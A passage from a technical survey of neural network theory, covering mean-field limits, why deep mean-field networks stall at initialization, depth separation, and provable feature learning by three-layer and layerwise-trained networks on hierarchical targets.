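e^(K(1 + Tᴷ)) · (1/√m + √ε) · √(log(3(T + 1)m²/δ + e))

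of its counterpart up to time T. Here ε ≤ 1 is the step size, and the constant K depends on bounds for the activation functions, the loss, the data and the starting weights.

The bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/√m, and the dimension of the data does not appear in it. For m = 1,000, T = 1, δ = 0.01 and a negligible step size, the last two factors multiply to about 0.14. But with K = 2, the exponential factor is about 55 at T = 1 and 22,000 at T = 2. The theorem therefore establishes that the limit is correct but is little help in estimating how wide a real network must be. In Nguyen's 2019 experiments on real, high-dimensional data, widths of about 1,000 were typically enough to show mean-field behaviour.

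### A convergence theorem for three layers

Pham and Nguyen use their limit to give the first global convergence guarantee for three-layer mean-field networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses a fresh example, so the theorem concerns the expected loss on new data, unlike the kernel theorems about training loss. It makes five main assumptions:

- The hidden activation functions are bounded and smooth, and the slope of the second one is never zero. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not.
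- The starting weights are independent. Those of the first layer cover the whole space of possible values, and those of the other layers are bounded.
- Weighted sums of first-layer neurons can approximate any function of the input, in mean square.
- Training converges, and the middle weights slow down uniformly. For every first-layer neuron, the average speed of its outgoing weights falls below any given threshold by the same time.
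- The outer layer is either frozen, with some nonzero weights, or trained from a start with a lower loss than a network whose outer weights are all zero.

If the loss is convex in the output, it then tends to the lowest value that any function of the input could achieve. Under the theorem, a non-convex loss tends to zero if the target is an exact function of the input and the loss is zero wherever its derivative is zero.

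The proof uses the middle layer. Once training has converged, the gradient of every middle weight is zero. For each pair of neurons, this means that

E[r(x) aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ) σ(wₖ · x)] = 0

where r is now the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and the output is linear for simplicity. Fix a second-layer neuron j whose outer weight is not zero. The product r(x)aⱼσ′(z₂ⱼ) is then uncorrelated with every first-layer neuron. If the first-layer neurons can approximate every function, the product must be zero on almost every input. Since neither aⱼ nor the slope is zero, r(x) must be zero. This step does not require the loss to be convex, because the universal approximation property does the work.

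The first-layer neurons may not remain diverse, which leaves a gap in this argument. A network that learns a simple target may end with its neurons clustered at a few weight vectors, and combinations of these neurons cannot approximate every function. Pham and Nguyen show that the clustering cannot be complete at any finite time. A continuous map takes each neuron's starting weights to its current weights, and they use a topological argument to show that the current weights still cover the whole space. So at every finite time, there are first-layer neurons at or near any given weight vector u. The middle weights leaving these neurons slow to a halt, so the correlation with σ(u · x) tends to zero for every u, even if no neuron remains near u in the limit.

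Sirignano and Spiliopoulos had reached a similar conclusion by assuming that the final distribution of the weights has a density, which excludes the clustered solutions. Pham and Nguyen allow clustered solutions but assume that the middle weights slow uniformly. They also prove that this part of their assumption is necessary for global convergence.

The last assumption on the list is more restrictive than it looks. If the middle weights start with mean zero and the second activation is tanh, every z₂ⱼ starts at zero in the limit. The network's initial output is then the same as if all its outer weights were zero, and the condition for a trained outer layer fails. The assumption seems easy to repair. It is meant to rule out an endpoint where all the outer weights are zero. Since gradient flow never raises the loss, any drop in the loss during training would also rule out that endpoint.

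A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no training time. It takes the step size to zero, then the width to infinity, and finally the time to infinity, so it does not guarantee that a network of some fixed width will reach a low loss. Polynomial guarantees do exist for particular targets, including one that Ren, Zhou and Ge proved for a three-layer mean-field network.

### Where four layers get stuck

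For deeper networks, Pham and Nguyen's companion theorem requires starting weights that are correlated in a special way. Hajjar and colleagues show why the usual independent weights don't work. They consider mean-field networks with four or more layers, weights with mean zero, the usual mean-field learning rates, and a smooth activation function with σ(0) = 0. In the infinite-width limit, such a network starts at a stationary point, so its output is still zero for every input after any fixed number of steps.

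The result follows from counting the random averages, each of which starts at only about 1/√m. Near zero, σ(z) is approximately σ′(0)z, so a small weighted sum produces a similarly small feature. Each forward or backward pass through an untrained middle matrix therefore multiplies the signal by about 1/√m.

In a four-layer network, the learning rates cancel the powers of m that come from the multipliers, and the first step changes the middle weights by amounts proportional to

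ΔW₃ⱼₖ ∝ aⱼ h₂ₖ

ΔW₂ₖᵢ ∝ [(1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ W₃ⱼₖ] h₁ᵢ

The feature h₂ₖ is of order 1/√m because it has come forward through W₂. The bracket in the second line is of the same order because the signal has come back through W₃. The update to the outer weights contains h₃, which has passed through both matrices, and the update to W₁ contains a backward signal that has also passed through both. In general, a layer's first update contains one factor of 1/√m for every middle matrix except its own:

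| Layers in the network | Change in W₁ | Change in each middle matrix | Change in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none present | 1 |
| 3 | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m |
| 4 | 1/m | 1/√m | 1/m |

These are changes to individual weights whose initial size is of order one. In the four-layer network, they all vanish as the width grows. The features are still close to zero after the step, so the same count applies to the next step.

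A three-layer network escapes because it has only one middle matrix. The update to W₂ⱼₖ is −η r aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ) h₁ₖ, where η is the part of the learning rate that does not depend on m. The outer weight aⱼ and the first-layer feature h₁ₖ are both of order one, since neither has passed through a random average. On a new input with first-layer features h₁′, the changes add up instead of cancelling, and z₂ⱼ moves by

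−η r aⱼ σ′(0) (h₁ · h₁′)/m

The overlap of the features, divided by m, is of order one, so each second-layer neuron moves in proportion to its own outer weight, and the output on the training example moves towards the target. The first and outer layers begin to change appreciably on the second step.

If σ(0) is not zero, as with the sigmoid, a deep network does move, but in the limit its output after the first step is the same for every input.

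The theorem fixes the number of steps before taking the width to infinity. At finite width, the network may eventually leave the neighbourhood of zero. In a linear network, the relevant parts of the middle matrices behave much like a chain of small weights, each starting at about 1/√m. The time to escape grows like ln m for four layers, √m for five and m for six. At a width of 10,000, these times are roughly 5, 100 and several thousand units (steps multiplied by η). A four-layer network of practical width would therefore escape fairly quickly, while a much deeper one could remain stuck for an entire training run.

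Hajjar and colleagues ran experiments of the second kind. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST for 600 steps with η = 0.01, or 6 time units. With the standard mean-field rates, the test accuracy was 9.8% for every activation function, about what random guessing gives with ten classes.

### Ways to escape

Raising the learning rates permanently does not help. For a class of smooth activation functions that includes the square of ReLU, Hajjar and colleagues prove that rates large enough to move every layer on the first step make the signals blow up on the second. By then the features are no longer small, so the extra amplification of the gradients is unnecessary.

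Starting the weights with a nonzero mean keeps the averages from vanishing, so the ordinary mean-field learning rates suffice. But each average converges to the same number for every neuron, so all the neurons in the interior hidden layers respond identically. Every weight in a matrix between those layers changes by the same amount, so the matrix trains as if it had a single parameter, however wide the layers are. The best test accuracy with any activation function was 20.9% on MNIST and 15.4% on greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

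Another option is to remove the factor of 1/m from the biases, which keeps the features away from zero. But the weighted sums beyond the first hidden layer are still of order 1/√m or less at the start, so the biases outweigh the input's contribution. In the limit, the first updates to the later layers do not depend on the training input. The backward signals still vanish at first, so this method also needs larger learning rates for the first step. Its best accuracies, 11.3% on MNIST and 10.0% on CIFAR-10, were close to chance.

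The method that works uses very large learning rates for the first step and the usual mean-field rates afterwards. For a ReLU network with four layers, the first-step rates are of order m² for the first and outer layers and m^(5/2) for the middle ones. At a width of 1,000, the rates for the first and outer layers are 1,000 times their usual value of m, and those for the middle layers are about 32 times their usual value of m². The required powers of m increase with depth. Because the direction of the first step matters so much, Hajjar and colleagues average it over a batch of 512 images in their experiments. They also calibrate its size so that the signals in the middle layers are about 1.

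At infinite width, training under mean-field scaling with one large first step is equivalent to running μP and removing the middle matrices' random starting values after the first update. The two scalings give the same first update once the base learning rate is adjusted. After that, the starting values still contribute signals of order one under μP, but under mean-field scaling their contribution disappears as the network widens.

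Test accuracies on MNIST, in percent, show what the deletion does. GELU and ELU are smooth relatives of ReLU.

| | ReLU | GELU | ELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, usual rates | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Mean-field, large first step | 11.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| μP | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 90.5 |

The large first step did better than μP with ELU and tanh, but it barely worked with ReLU. The comparison between methods is rough, because they all used the same base learning rate and only the large-first-step method calibrated its first step.

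A plausible cause of the ReLU failure is that, after the deletion, each middle matrix consists of little more than one gradient update, which may stretch signals in only a few directions. Hajjar and colleagues passed 5,000 MNIST images through the networks after the first step and measured how many independent directions the features spanned. With ReLU and a large first step, the number fell to one in the last hidden layers, so the features of different images differed only in scale. Under μP it stayed at about a hundred or more with every activation function, probably because the random matrices remained and kept the images apart. It is still unclear why ReLU does so much worse than the smoother functions.

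## What three-layer networks provably learn by gradient descent

Pham and Nguyen's theorem gives no training time, and the kernel theorems give no reason to prefer a deep network. Stronger guarantees exist for a few carefully chosen targets, and they combine up to three claims: a three-layer network of moderate width can represent a function that no two-layer network of moderate width can approximate, gradient descent finds that representation, and it does so from fewer examples than other methods need. A moderate width here is one that grows like a power of the input dimension d, not exponentially.

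### The gap in representation

A hidden neuron in a two-layer network computes σ(w · x + b), which depends only on the component of x along w. A function of the length ‖x‖ changes in the same way in every direction, so it is awkward to express as a sum of such neurons. A three-layer network can build it in two stages. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate with a piecewise linear curve, and the middle weights add these to approximate ‖x‖². The second hidden layer then applies a function to that number.

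Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, prove such a gap for Gaussian inputs and the target sin(4π√d ‖x‖²). Their proof averages each neuron over all rotations of the input, because only the part left after averaging can help match a rotationally symmetric target. Averaging multiplies the squared size of a neuron's degree-n polynomial part by E[V₁ⁿ], where V₁ is one coordinate of a random unit vector. For n = d, this factor is at most 2^(−d/2). The target oscillates so fast that a substantial part of it has degree d or higher, so a two-layer network with bounded weights needs a width of order 2^(d/4). A three-layer network reaches error ε with a width of order d^(7/2)/ε. At d = 200, the two-layer width is about 10¹⁵ and the three-layer width is about 10⁸/ε. The proof assistant Lean has checked all the theorems.

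According to *Every Layer Counts* (2026), some of the best-known lower bounds of this kind allow weights of any size but use heavy-tailed inputs, whose norms are often very large, while others use bounded inputs but limit the two-layer network's weights. Bortolotto and colleagues use Gaussian inputs instead and keep the limit on the weights.

None of this shows that gradient descent can find the deeper network's weights.

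### Targets that depend on the length of the input

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, turned one of these gaps into a training result, the first of its kind as far as they know. Their target is 1 if ‖x‖ ≤ λ and 0 otherwise, for some λ between 1 and 2. The network is

f(x) = clip( Σⱼ aⱼ erf(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) )

where erf is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. As Safran and Lee point out, this is not strictly a three-layer network, because no weights follow the clip. It amounts to one whose second hidden layer has a single neuron with a fixed outer weight.

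The clip makes the target much easier to represent, because the sum it clips only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside. Without the clip, the network would have to output exactly 1 inside and 0 outside.

Safran and Lee freeze the hidden neurons at their random starting weights and train only the aⱼ, by ordinary gradient descent. The clip can make even this problem non-convex. For rotationally symmetric inputs that satisfy mild conditions, they prove that the squared test error falls below any chosen ε, using a width, sample size and number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The theorem requires a width of at least 12,000⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, and more than 10⁵² examples, although Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants. According to Nichani and colleagues, the sample size grows with dimension as d³⁶.

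Without the clip, two lower bounds apply. The first is for a heavy-tailed input distribution, on which no two-layer network of less than exponential width reaches a squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴, whatever algorithm trains it. The second is for inputs that are the sum of two random unit vectors. To reach an error ε below 1/400 on these inputs, a two-layer network needs either a very large width or very large weights, and gradient descent with stable step sizes cannot make the weights that large quickly. Training to that error takes a time that grows exponentially with the smaller of d and 1/√ε, up to logarithms.

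Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, train both hidden layers at once. Their target is max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), which Safran and colleagues had shown in 2019 to be out of reach for two-layer networks of polynomial width. The first hidden layer produces a single number F(x), and the second sees only that number:

F(x) = (1/m₁) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖ σ(wₖ · x)

f(x) = (1/m₂) Σⱼ σ(vⱼ F(x) + bⱼ)

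This bottleneck avoids the main difficulty of mean-field theory with two hidden layers, which is that each middle weight belongs to a pair of neurons. With the bottleneck, each neuron has its own short list of weights, so one distribution per layer describes the network completely.

If the vectors wₖ point evenly in all directions, F(x) equals α‖x‖, where α is proportional to the average of ‖wₖ‖². A second-layer neuron with weight −1/α and bias 1 then computes the target exactly. In an infinitely wide network, the symmetry of the inputs and the target keeps the wₖ pointing evenly in all directions, so training only has to adjust α and the second layer's weights.

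At finite width, F(x) differs slightly from α‖x‖, and the difference could grow exponentially during training. Ren and colleagues control it by splitting the loss into the loss the network would have if F(x) were exactly α‖x‖ and a term that measures how far F(x) is from α‖x‖. The gradients of the two parts barely interfere, so training reduces both. The loss falls below ε in polynomial time, with a polynomial number of first-layer neurons and a constant number of second-layer ones. The theorem assumes gradient flow on the expected loss, which amounts to unlimited data, with large gradients clipped because the average of ‖x‖² is infinite for these inputs.

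In both results, the useful feature is known in advance to be the length of the input. Random neurons pointing in all directions already supply it, so neither network has to learn which feature matters.

### One gradient step that finds a quadratic feature

Nichani and colleagues study targets of the form y = g(xᵀAx), where A is a symmetric matrix and g is a function of one variable. The network is given neither A nor g. The unknown feature, xᵀAx, is a weighted sum of squares and products of the coordinates of x, with 5,050 coefficients in 100 dimensions.

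The network is

f(x) = (1/m₂) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · h₁(x) + bⱼ), with h₁(x) = σ(W₁x)

Here wⱼ is row j of the middle matrix W₂. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the rows of W₁ as random unit vectors and keep them fixed throughout. Set W₂ and the biases to zero, and set each aⱼ to 1 or −1 at random.
2. Take one large gradient step on W₂, using n examples.
3. Draw new biases at random.
4. Train the outer weights a on n fresh examples, with weight decay and with everything else fixed.

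The last step is a convex least-squares problem, so the interesting part is the single step on W₂. The output is zero before it, which makes the residual on each example −yᵢ. All the weighted sums in the second hidden layer are also zero, and the proof takes the slope of ReLU there to be 1. The backward signal of neuron j is then proportional to aⱼ, and the gradient formula for a middle layer gives

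wⱼ = c aⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ h₁(xᵢ)

where c collects the learning rate and the widths. All the rows of W₂ are equal up to sign. On a new input x, neuron j therefore receives aⱼφ(x), with

φ(x) = c (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (h₁(xᵢ) · h₁(x))

The number φ(x) is a sum of the training targets, each weighted by the overlap between the features of its input and those of x. After the gradient step, every neuron in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(±φ(x) + bⱼ), so the network's output depends on x only through φ(x). Training the outer layer then fits a function of this single variable.

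It remains to show that φ(x) is nearly proportional to xᵀAx. When the first hidden layer is wide, the feature overlap approaches a fixed kernel. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, weighting the targets by this kernel shrinks their degree-k polynomial part by a factor of about dᵏ. The target has mean zero, so it has no degree-0 part, and it is the same at x and −x, so it has no odd-degree parts. The degree-2 part therefore dominates. At d = 100, for example, the kernel shrinks the degree-4 part about 10,000 times more than the degree-2 part.

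For example, let q(x) be the sum of the squares of the first d/2 coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the rest, all divided by √(2d). In high dimensions, q behaves like a standard normal variable. Let the target be y = max(0, q) − 0.4, where subtracting 0.4 makes the mean about zero.

The degree-2 part of y contains no product such as x₁x₂, because flipping the sign of x₁ changes the sign of the product but not y. It contains no difference such as x₁² − x₂² either, because swapping the two coordinates changes the sign of the difference but not y. This leaves only a multiple of q, and the multiple is ½ because the average of q × max(0, q) is half the average of q². The single gradient step therefore makes φ(x) approximately proportional to q(x), although the network is trained only on y. The outer layer then has to fit the bend at q = 0, which is easy in one dimension.

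A general matrix A lacks these symmetries. Nichani and colleagues instead use the fact that xᵀAx is nearly Gaussian in high dimensions if no eigenvalue of A dominates. Any quadratic function uncorrelated with xᵀAx is then nearly independent of it. The degree-2 part of the target is therefore approximately E[g′(z)] xᵀAx, where z is a standard normal variable. In the example, g has slope 0 on one side of zero and slope 1 on the other, so E[g′(z)] is again ½.

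### How many examples the step needs

The number of examples needed depends on how large the useful part of φ(x) is relative to sampling noise. Leaving out the factor c, the useful part is about 1/d². With ReLU in the first hidden layer, the feature overlap contains a constant of order one. Averaging the product of that constant and n random targets gives noise of about 1/√n, which is smaller than the signal only when n exceeds d⁴, or 100 million examples at d = 100.

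In an April 2025 revision, Nichani and colleagues showed that d² examples, or 10,000 at d = 100, are enough if the first activation function has no constant or linear part. A typical overlap between two inputs is then about 1/d, so the noise falls to 1/(d√n). In both cases the first hidden layer needs about d² neurons, and the second needs far fewer.

If g is a polynomial of degree p, then y is a polynomial of degree 2p in the input, and a kernel method needs about d^(2p) examples. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

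| Method | Examples | At d = 100, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods | d^(2p) | 10¹⁶ |
| Three layers, 2019 analysis by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang | d^(p+1) | 10¹⁰ |
| Three layers, one step on W₂ | d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| The same, with no constant or linear part in the first activation | d² | 10⁴ |

The kernel needs so many examples because it must learn the highest-degree parts of the target directly. The three-layer network learns the feature from the degree-2 part and gets the rest by applying a one-variable function to that feature.

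The theorem's bound on the squared test error contains a term that more data does not reduce. When g has bounded slope, this term is of order d^(−1/6), even for the most favourable matrices A. Ignoring constants, it is 0.46 at d = 100 and falls to 0.1 only at d = 1,000,000. For comparison, the target's mean square is at most 1. The bound is better when g is a polynomial.

Nichani and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks cannot match this result for a target like the one in the example, max(0, xᵀAx) minus its mean. For a two-layer network to reach a squared error ε, its width or its largest weight must be at least about exp(C log(dε)/√ε), for some constant C. At the three-layer network's error of d^(−1/6), this bound is d raised to a power proportional to d^(1/12). The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in d, but the gap between the two kinds of network grows very slowly, because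 d^(1/12) is only about 3 when d is a million.

### Features of higher degree

Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the method to targets g(p(x)), where the feature p has degree k and g is a polynomial of degree q. They prove that about dᵏ examples are enough, whereas kernel methods need about d^(kq). With k = q = 3 and d = 40, dᵏ is 64,000 examples and d^(kq) is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

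The network has a one-number bottleneck F(x) and a skip connection around the second hidden layer:

f(x) = F(x) + Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(vⱼ F(x) + bⱼ), with F(x) = u · σ(W₁x + s)

Gradient descent first trains u for many steps while a stays at zero, and then trains a on fresh examples. The other weights keep their starting values. Each stage is a convex problem, equivalent to a kernel method with fixed features. The two stages together are not a kernel method, because the features in the second stage depend on what the network learned in the first.

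During the first stage, the network fits the best polynomial of degree k to the target. Wang and colleagues prove that this polynomial is close to E[g′(z)] p(x), the same relation as in the quadratic case. For quadratic features, the method needs d² examples, the fewest any method can use, up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement over the original d⁴ to taking many steps instead of one. The 2025 revision shows that a single step can also achieve d² with a suitable activation function, so taking many steps is not the only remedy for the noise.

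The feature must be a polynomial made up of about d terms of similar size, each depending on its own few directions, so that their sum is nearly Gaussian. The function g must also have a nonzero average slope. This excludes even functions such as g(z) = z² − 1, for which the first stage has almost no signal to learn from.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights together with Adam instead of in two stages. The feature was a sum of cubic polynomials, one per coordinate, and g was a cube. For dimensions from 16 to 40, the test error approached zero at roughly d³ examples, as the theory predicts for staged training. With more examples than that, the correlation between F(x) and the true feature approached 1.

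### Several features at once

A single step from W₂ = 0 can find only one feature, because all the rows of W₂ end up equal except for their signs. Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, solve this for targets that depend on r quadratic features, where r is much smaller than d. They start the rows at small random values and use an activation function that equals t² near zero. Its slope is 2t, so the gradient for each row depends on that row's starting value:

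wⱼ = c aⱼ M wⱼ(0), with M = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ h₁(xᵢ) h₁(xᵢ)ᵀ

Weight decay removes the starting value. The rows now contain different combinations of the features and together span all r of them. The outer layer then fits a polynomial in r variables instead of a function of one variable.

The conditions on the target are nearly the reverse of those for a single feature. As a function of the features, the target must have almost no linear part, because otherwise the step would mainly find one linear combination of them. The sum of the squared features, for example, meets this condition, unlike the plain sum. The step needs about d⁴ examples because the information comes from the degree-4 part of the target. Fu and colleagues argue that no method based on a single gradient step can do much better.

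Once the network has learned the features in the first stage, it can learn a different function of them by retraining the outer layer. The number of examples this takes depends on r and on the degree p of the new function, but on d only through logarithmic factors. This is a simple model of transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task adapts quickly to another.

The guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. It requires a first hidden layer of about d⁶r^(p+1) neurons, and its error bound includes a term of r^(p+2)/d^(1/6). If we ignore constants, with three features and p = 4, this term falls below 1 only when d exceeds 10¹⁷. Fu and colleagues' experiments use three features in 8 to 32 dimensions, with 20,000 and 10,000 neurons in the two hidden layers.

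### Lower bounds and comparisons of upper bounds

Lower bounds that rule out two-layer networks exist for only three of these targets: the ball, max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) and max(0, xᵀAx). The first two bounds are strongest at very high accuracy. For the ball, the bound that holds for every algorithm applies only to squared errors below a constant times 1/d⁴, and 1/d⁴ is 10⁻⁸ at d = 100. The bound for max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) applies only at an accuracy of order 1/d⁶. The bound for max(0, xᵀAx) covers larger errors but does not rule out two-layer networks with huge weights, so it needs a further argument that gradient descent cannot reach such weights in polynomial time.

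For the polynomial targets, the proved lower bounds apply only to kernel methods. They show that a network has to learn features, but not that it needs a second hidden layer. Two-layer networks outside the kernel regime can also beat kernels when the target depends on a few directions in the input. Those guarantees do not cover a function of xᵀAx when A involves all d directions. Nichani and colleagues conjecture a lower bound for two-layer networks in that case, but nobody has proved it. The gap in width cannot be exponential, because a polynomial of fixed degree is a sum of polynomially many functions of one direction each. The third layer can therefore help only by lowering the power of d.

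The positive results share a second set of restrictions:

| Result | Inputs | Weights that train | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Lee | Rotationally symmetric | Weights into the clipped neuron | One set, reused at every step |
| Ren and colleagues | Rotationally symmetric, heavy-tailed | Both hidden layers, together | Unlimited |
| Nichani and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere, for quadratic features | W₂ for one step, then a | Fresh set for each stage |
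| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian | Weights into the bottleneck, then a | Fresh set for each stage |
| Fu and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | W₂ for one step, then a | Fresh set for each stage |

These proofs rely heavily on symmetric inputs, which make the polynomial parts of different degrees uncorrelated and let the kernel shrink each degree by a known factor. Nichani and colleagues also prove a general theorem for other inputs, but they show only that the first stage learns a kernel-smoothed version of the target. They leave open what this learned feature would be for real images.

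Using fresh examples simplifies the proofs, because the learned feature is then independent of the data that train the outer layer, but it can also change what a network learns. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* compares two gradient steps on the same batch with two steps on separate batches. With separate batches, the hidden layer finds only directions along which the target has a linear part, while reusing the batch lets the second step also find directions where the target has no linear part. A two-layer network may therefore do better in ordinary training, which reuses its data, than an analysis with fresh examples suggests. In three-layer experiments, Dandi and colleagues saw no stark difference when the layers shared batches, and their networks beat the best possible performance of a shallow network.

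For understanding depth, the most important part of Nichani and colleagues' procedure is that it never trains the first layer, W₁. The inputs to W₂ therefore stay fixed, and the trained part is in effect a two-layer network that receives h₁(x) instead of x. It learns a linear function of h₁(x), just as an ordinary two-layer network learns a linear function of x. The learned feature is quadratic in x only because the random first layer is nonlinear. The proof shows what a second hidden layer adds even when the first learns nothing, but it doesn't address a middle layer whose inputs change during training. Nichani and colleagues call the joint training of W₁ and W₂ "incredibly challenging" to analyse. Ren, Zhou and Ge do train both hidden layers, but rotational symmetry reduces the first layer's role to a single number.

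Recent work has mostly widened the class of target functions that three-layer networks provably learn. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, cite a February 2026 paper by Tabanelli and colleagues among the studies of three-layer networks that learn such two-level targets. They also observe that proofs that depth helps training still mostly compare two layers with three. Their own theorem covers deeper networks, but these are also trained one layer at a time.

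## Training networks deeper than three layers

Most of the targets in the three-layer theorems have a single stage of hidden features. A deeper target has features built from other features, while the training data usually contain only the input and the final label. Most proofs for such targets use layerwise training, which trains the first layer to predict the label as well as it can, freezes it, and then trains the next layer on its outputs.

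A tree of majority votes shows why this can work. Each example has 243 inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, arranged in fixed groups of three. Each group is replaced by its majority vote, the votes are grouped in the same way, and after five levels the one remaining value is the label. Given the inputs in one of the original groups, the average label is the group's vote divided by 16, because each of the four higher levels halves the correlation. A layer that learns to predict the label from one group therefore computes that group's vote, up to a constant factor, even though the training data include only the inputs and the final label. Detecting a correlation of 1/16 takes about 16² = 256 examples.

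If each group passes on the product of its values instead of the majority, the label is the product of all 243 inputs, and no function of fewer inputs correlates with it. The first layer then has no correlation to learn from, so the strategy fails.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, give three conditions under which layerwise training should succeed, which they present as sufficient but not necessary. First, the label has to correlate with the lower-level features. Second, the signal has to be clean, meaning that the lower layers don't fit parts of the target that belong to higher levels. Third, fitting the signal has to produce features that later layers can use.

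### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the Random Hierarchy Model in 2024 as a kind of data on which depth should help. The label is a symbol. A rule picked at random from m options replaces it with s symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after L levels the result is a string of s^L symbols. The learner sees the string and the label but not the rules or the intermediate symbols.

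A small example has three symbols and two rules for each:

- A becomes AA or BC.
- B becomes BB or CA.
- C becomes CC or AB.

With two levels, the label A might become BC and then CACC. No pair appears in two rules, so every pair in the final string has only one possible origin. Pairs with the same origin, such as BB and CA, are synonyms. The first pair of the string also gives some information about the label:

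| First pair | Hidden symbol | Probability of label A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| AA or BC | A | ½, 0, ½ |
| BB or CA | B | ½, ½, 0 |
| CC or AB | C | 0, ½, ½ |

Synonyms have identical probabilities, while pairs from different hidden symbols have different ones, so a layer that learns these probabilities has in effect recovered the hidden symbol in a different encoding. This would not work if there were only two symbols, with A becoming AA or BB and B becoming AB or BA. The first hidden symbol would then be equally likely to be A or B whatever the label, so every row of the table would be the same.

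Ren and colleagues train a convolutional network one layer at a time, starting from the bottom. Each layer applies the same weights to every patch of s symbols, passing it through fixed random features and then a trainable matrix. Gradient descent with weight decay trains the matrix to predict the label from the first patch alone, without using the later layers. This problem is convex, and its solution approximates the probabilities in the table. The next layer takes these approximations, rescaled, as its inputs.

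The signal is weakest in the bottom layer. With randomly chosen rules, the probabilities for two patches l levels below the label differ by about m^(−l/2), so it takes about m^l examples to tell the patches apart. The bottom layer accounts for most of the total, which is about m^L examples times a polynomial in the other quantities. Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because the accuracy a lower layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above it.

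For m = 3, s = 2 and L = 5, the string has 32 symbols and m^L is 243. Based on heuristic arguments and experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues conjecture that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L) examples, which is 2 × 10¹⁵ here. The comparison is rough because m^L leaves out the theorem's other factors, which include the square of the number of distinct symbols times m²sL, or 810 with three distinct symbols. Ren and colleagues prove only that the deep network succeeds. They also build the patch size s into the network, so it doesn't have to discover which symbols belong together.

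### Labels for the intermediate steps

The signal need not weaken with depth if the data include labels for the intermediate steps. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, assumes that every example has n labels of varying difficulty. Images might have the labels "wheel", "window" and "car", where a car is present exactly when both a wheel and a window are. If 1 means present and −1 means absent, "car" is the sign of wheel + window − 1.

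In general, the labels form r levels. Each label in the lowest level is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K in the input, and each higher-level label is the sign of such a polynomial in lower-level labels. The learner gets all the labels for every training example but not the level of each label.

Each block of the residual network adds W_out σ(W_in u + b) to its input u. W_in and b are random and fixed, while W_out starts at zero. Stochastic gradient descent trains the W_out matrices one block at a time. Untrained blocks pass their input on unchanged, so each block's training problem is convex. The first block learns the lowest-level labels.

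The network can't learn the next level immediately, because a prediction of 0.1 has the right sign for a label of 1 but is too inaccurate to replace it in a polynomial. The proof uses extra blocks to sharpen the predictions. The function 1.5t − 0.5t³ moves every t between 0 and 1 closer to 1, and seven applications take 0.1 to 0.97. A block can approximate this function, so each further block shrinks the loss on the labels already learned. Once the loss is small enough, the network can learn the next level.

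For fixed K, the theorem guarantees a small error with a polynomial number of blocks, neurons and examples, but the polynomials are large. For a million training examples, the theorem requires more than 500 blocks per level even with the most favourable constants. The number of examples grows at least as n^(2K+1), which is 10¹⁰ for 100 labels and K = 2. Daniely says the bounds are probably far from optimal.

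The class of targets is unusually rich because any circuit of polynomial size can appear as one of the labels in a suitable hierarchy. Some targets therefore need a very deep network even to represent them. However, they can be learned mostly because the intermediate labels are provided. A circuit might compute a cryptographic function, which is probably infeasible to learn from its inputs and final outputs alone. Daniely argues that human labelling provides intermediate labels in practice, and models them as majority votes over random sets of k gates in the circuit. For a circuit with d gates per level and all possible d-bit inputs, slightly more than k²d² labels per level are enough, or about 90,000 for d = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms.

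Real training examples usually have only one of the labels that apply to them, such as "dog" but not "animal". Daniely notes that an efficient algorithm can still learn the hierarchy from such data, but leaves open whether gradient descent on a network can.

### Reducing the dimension layer by layer

Dandi and colleagues use only the final label and calculate how many examples an extra layer saves. Their basic target is

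y = g( (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼ P(zⱼ) ), with z = W*x

The input x is Gaussian with d dimensions. The unknown matrix W* reduces x to p numbers, where p is a power of d smaller than d. P is a polynomial of degree k, and the weighted sum h is a single number. In the main example, p = √d, g is tanh, and P(z) = z³ + z² − 3z − 1. The table leaves out constants.

| Learner | What it can fit | Examples | At d = 10,000 |
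|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Quadratic part in x | d² | 10⁸ |
| Kernel method | Cubic part in x | d³ | 10¹² |
| Two layers | Cubic approximation in z | d^1.5 | 10⁶ |
| Two layers | Degree-6 approximation in z | d³ | 10¹² |
| Three layers | The whole target | d^1.5 | 10⁶ |

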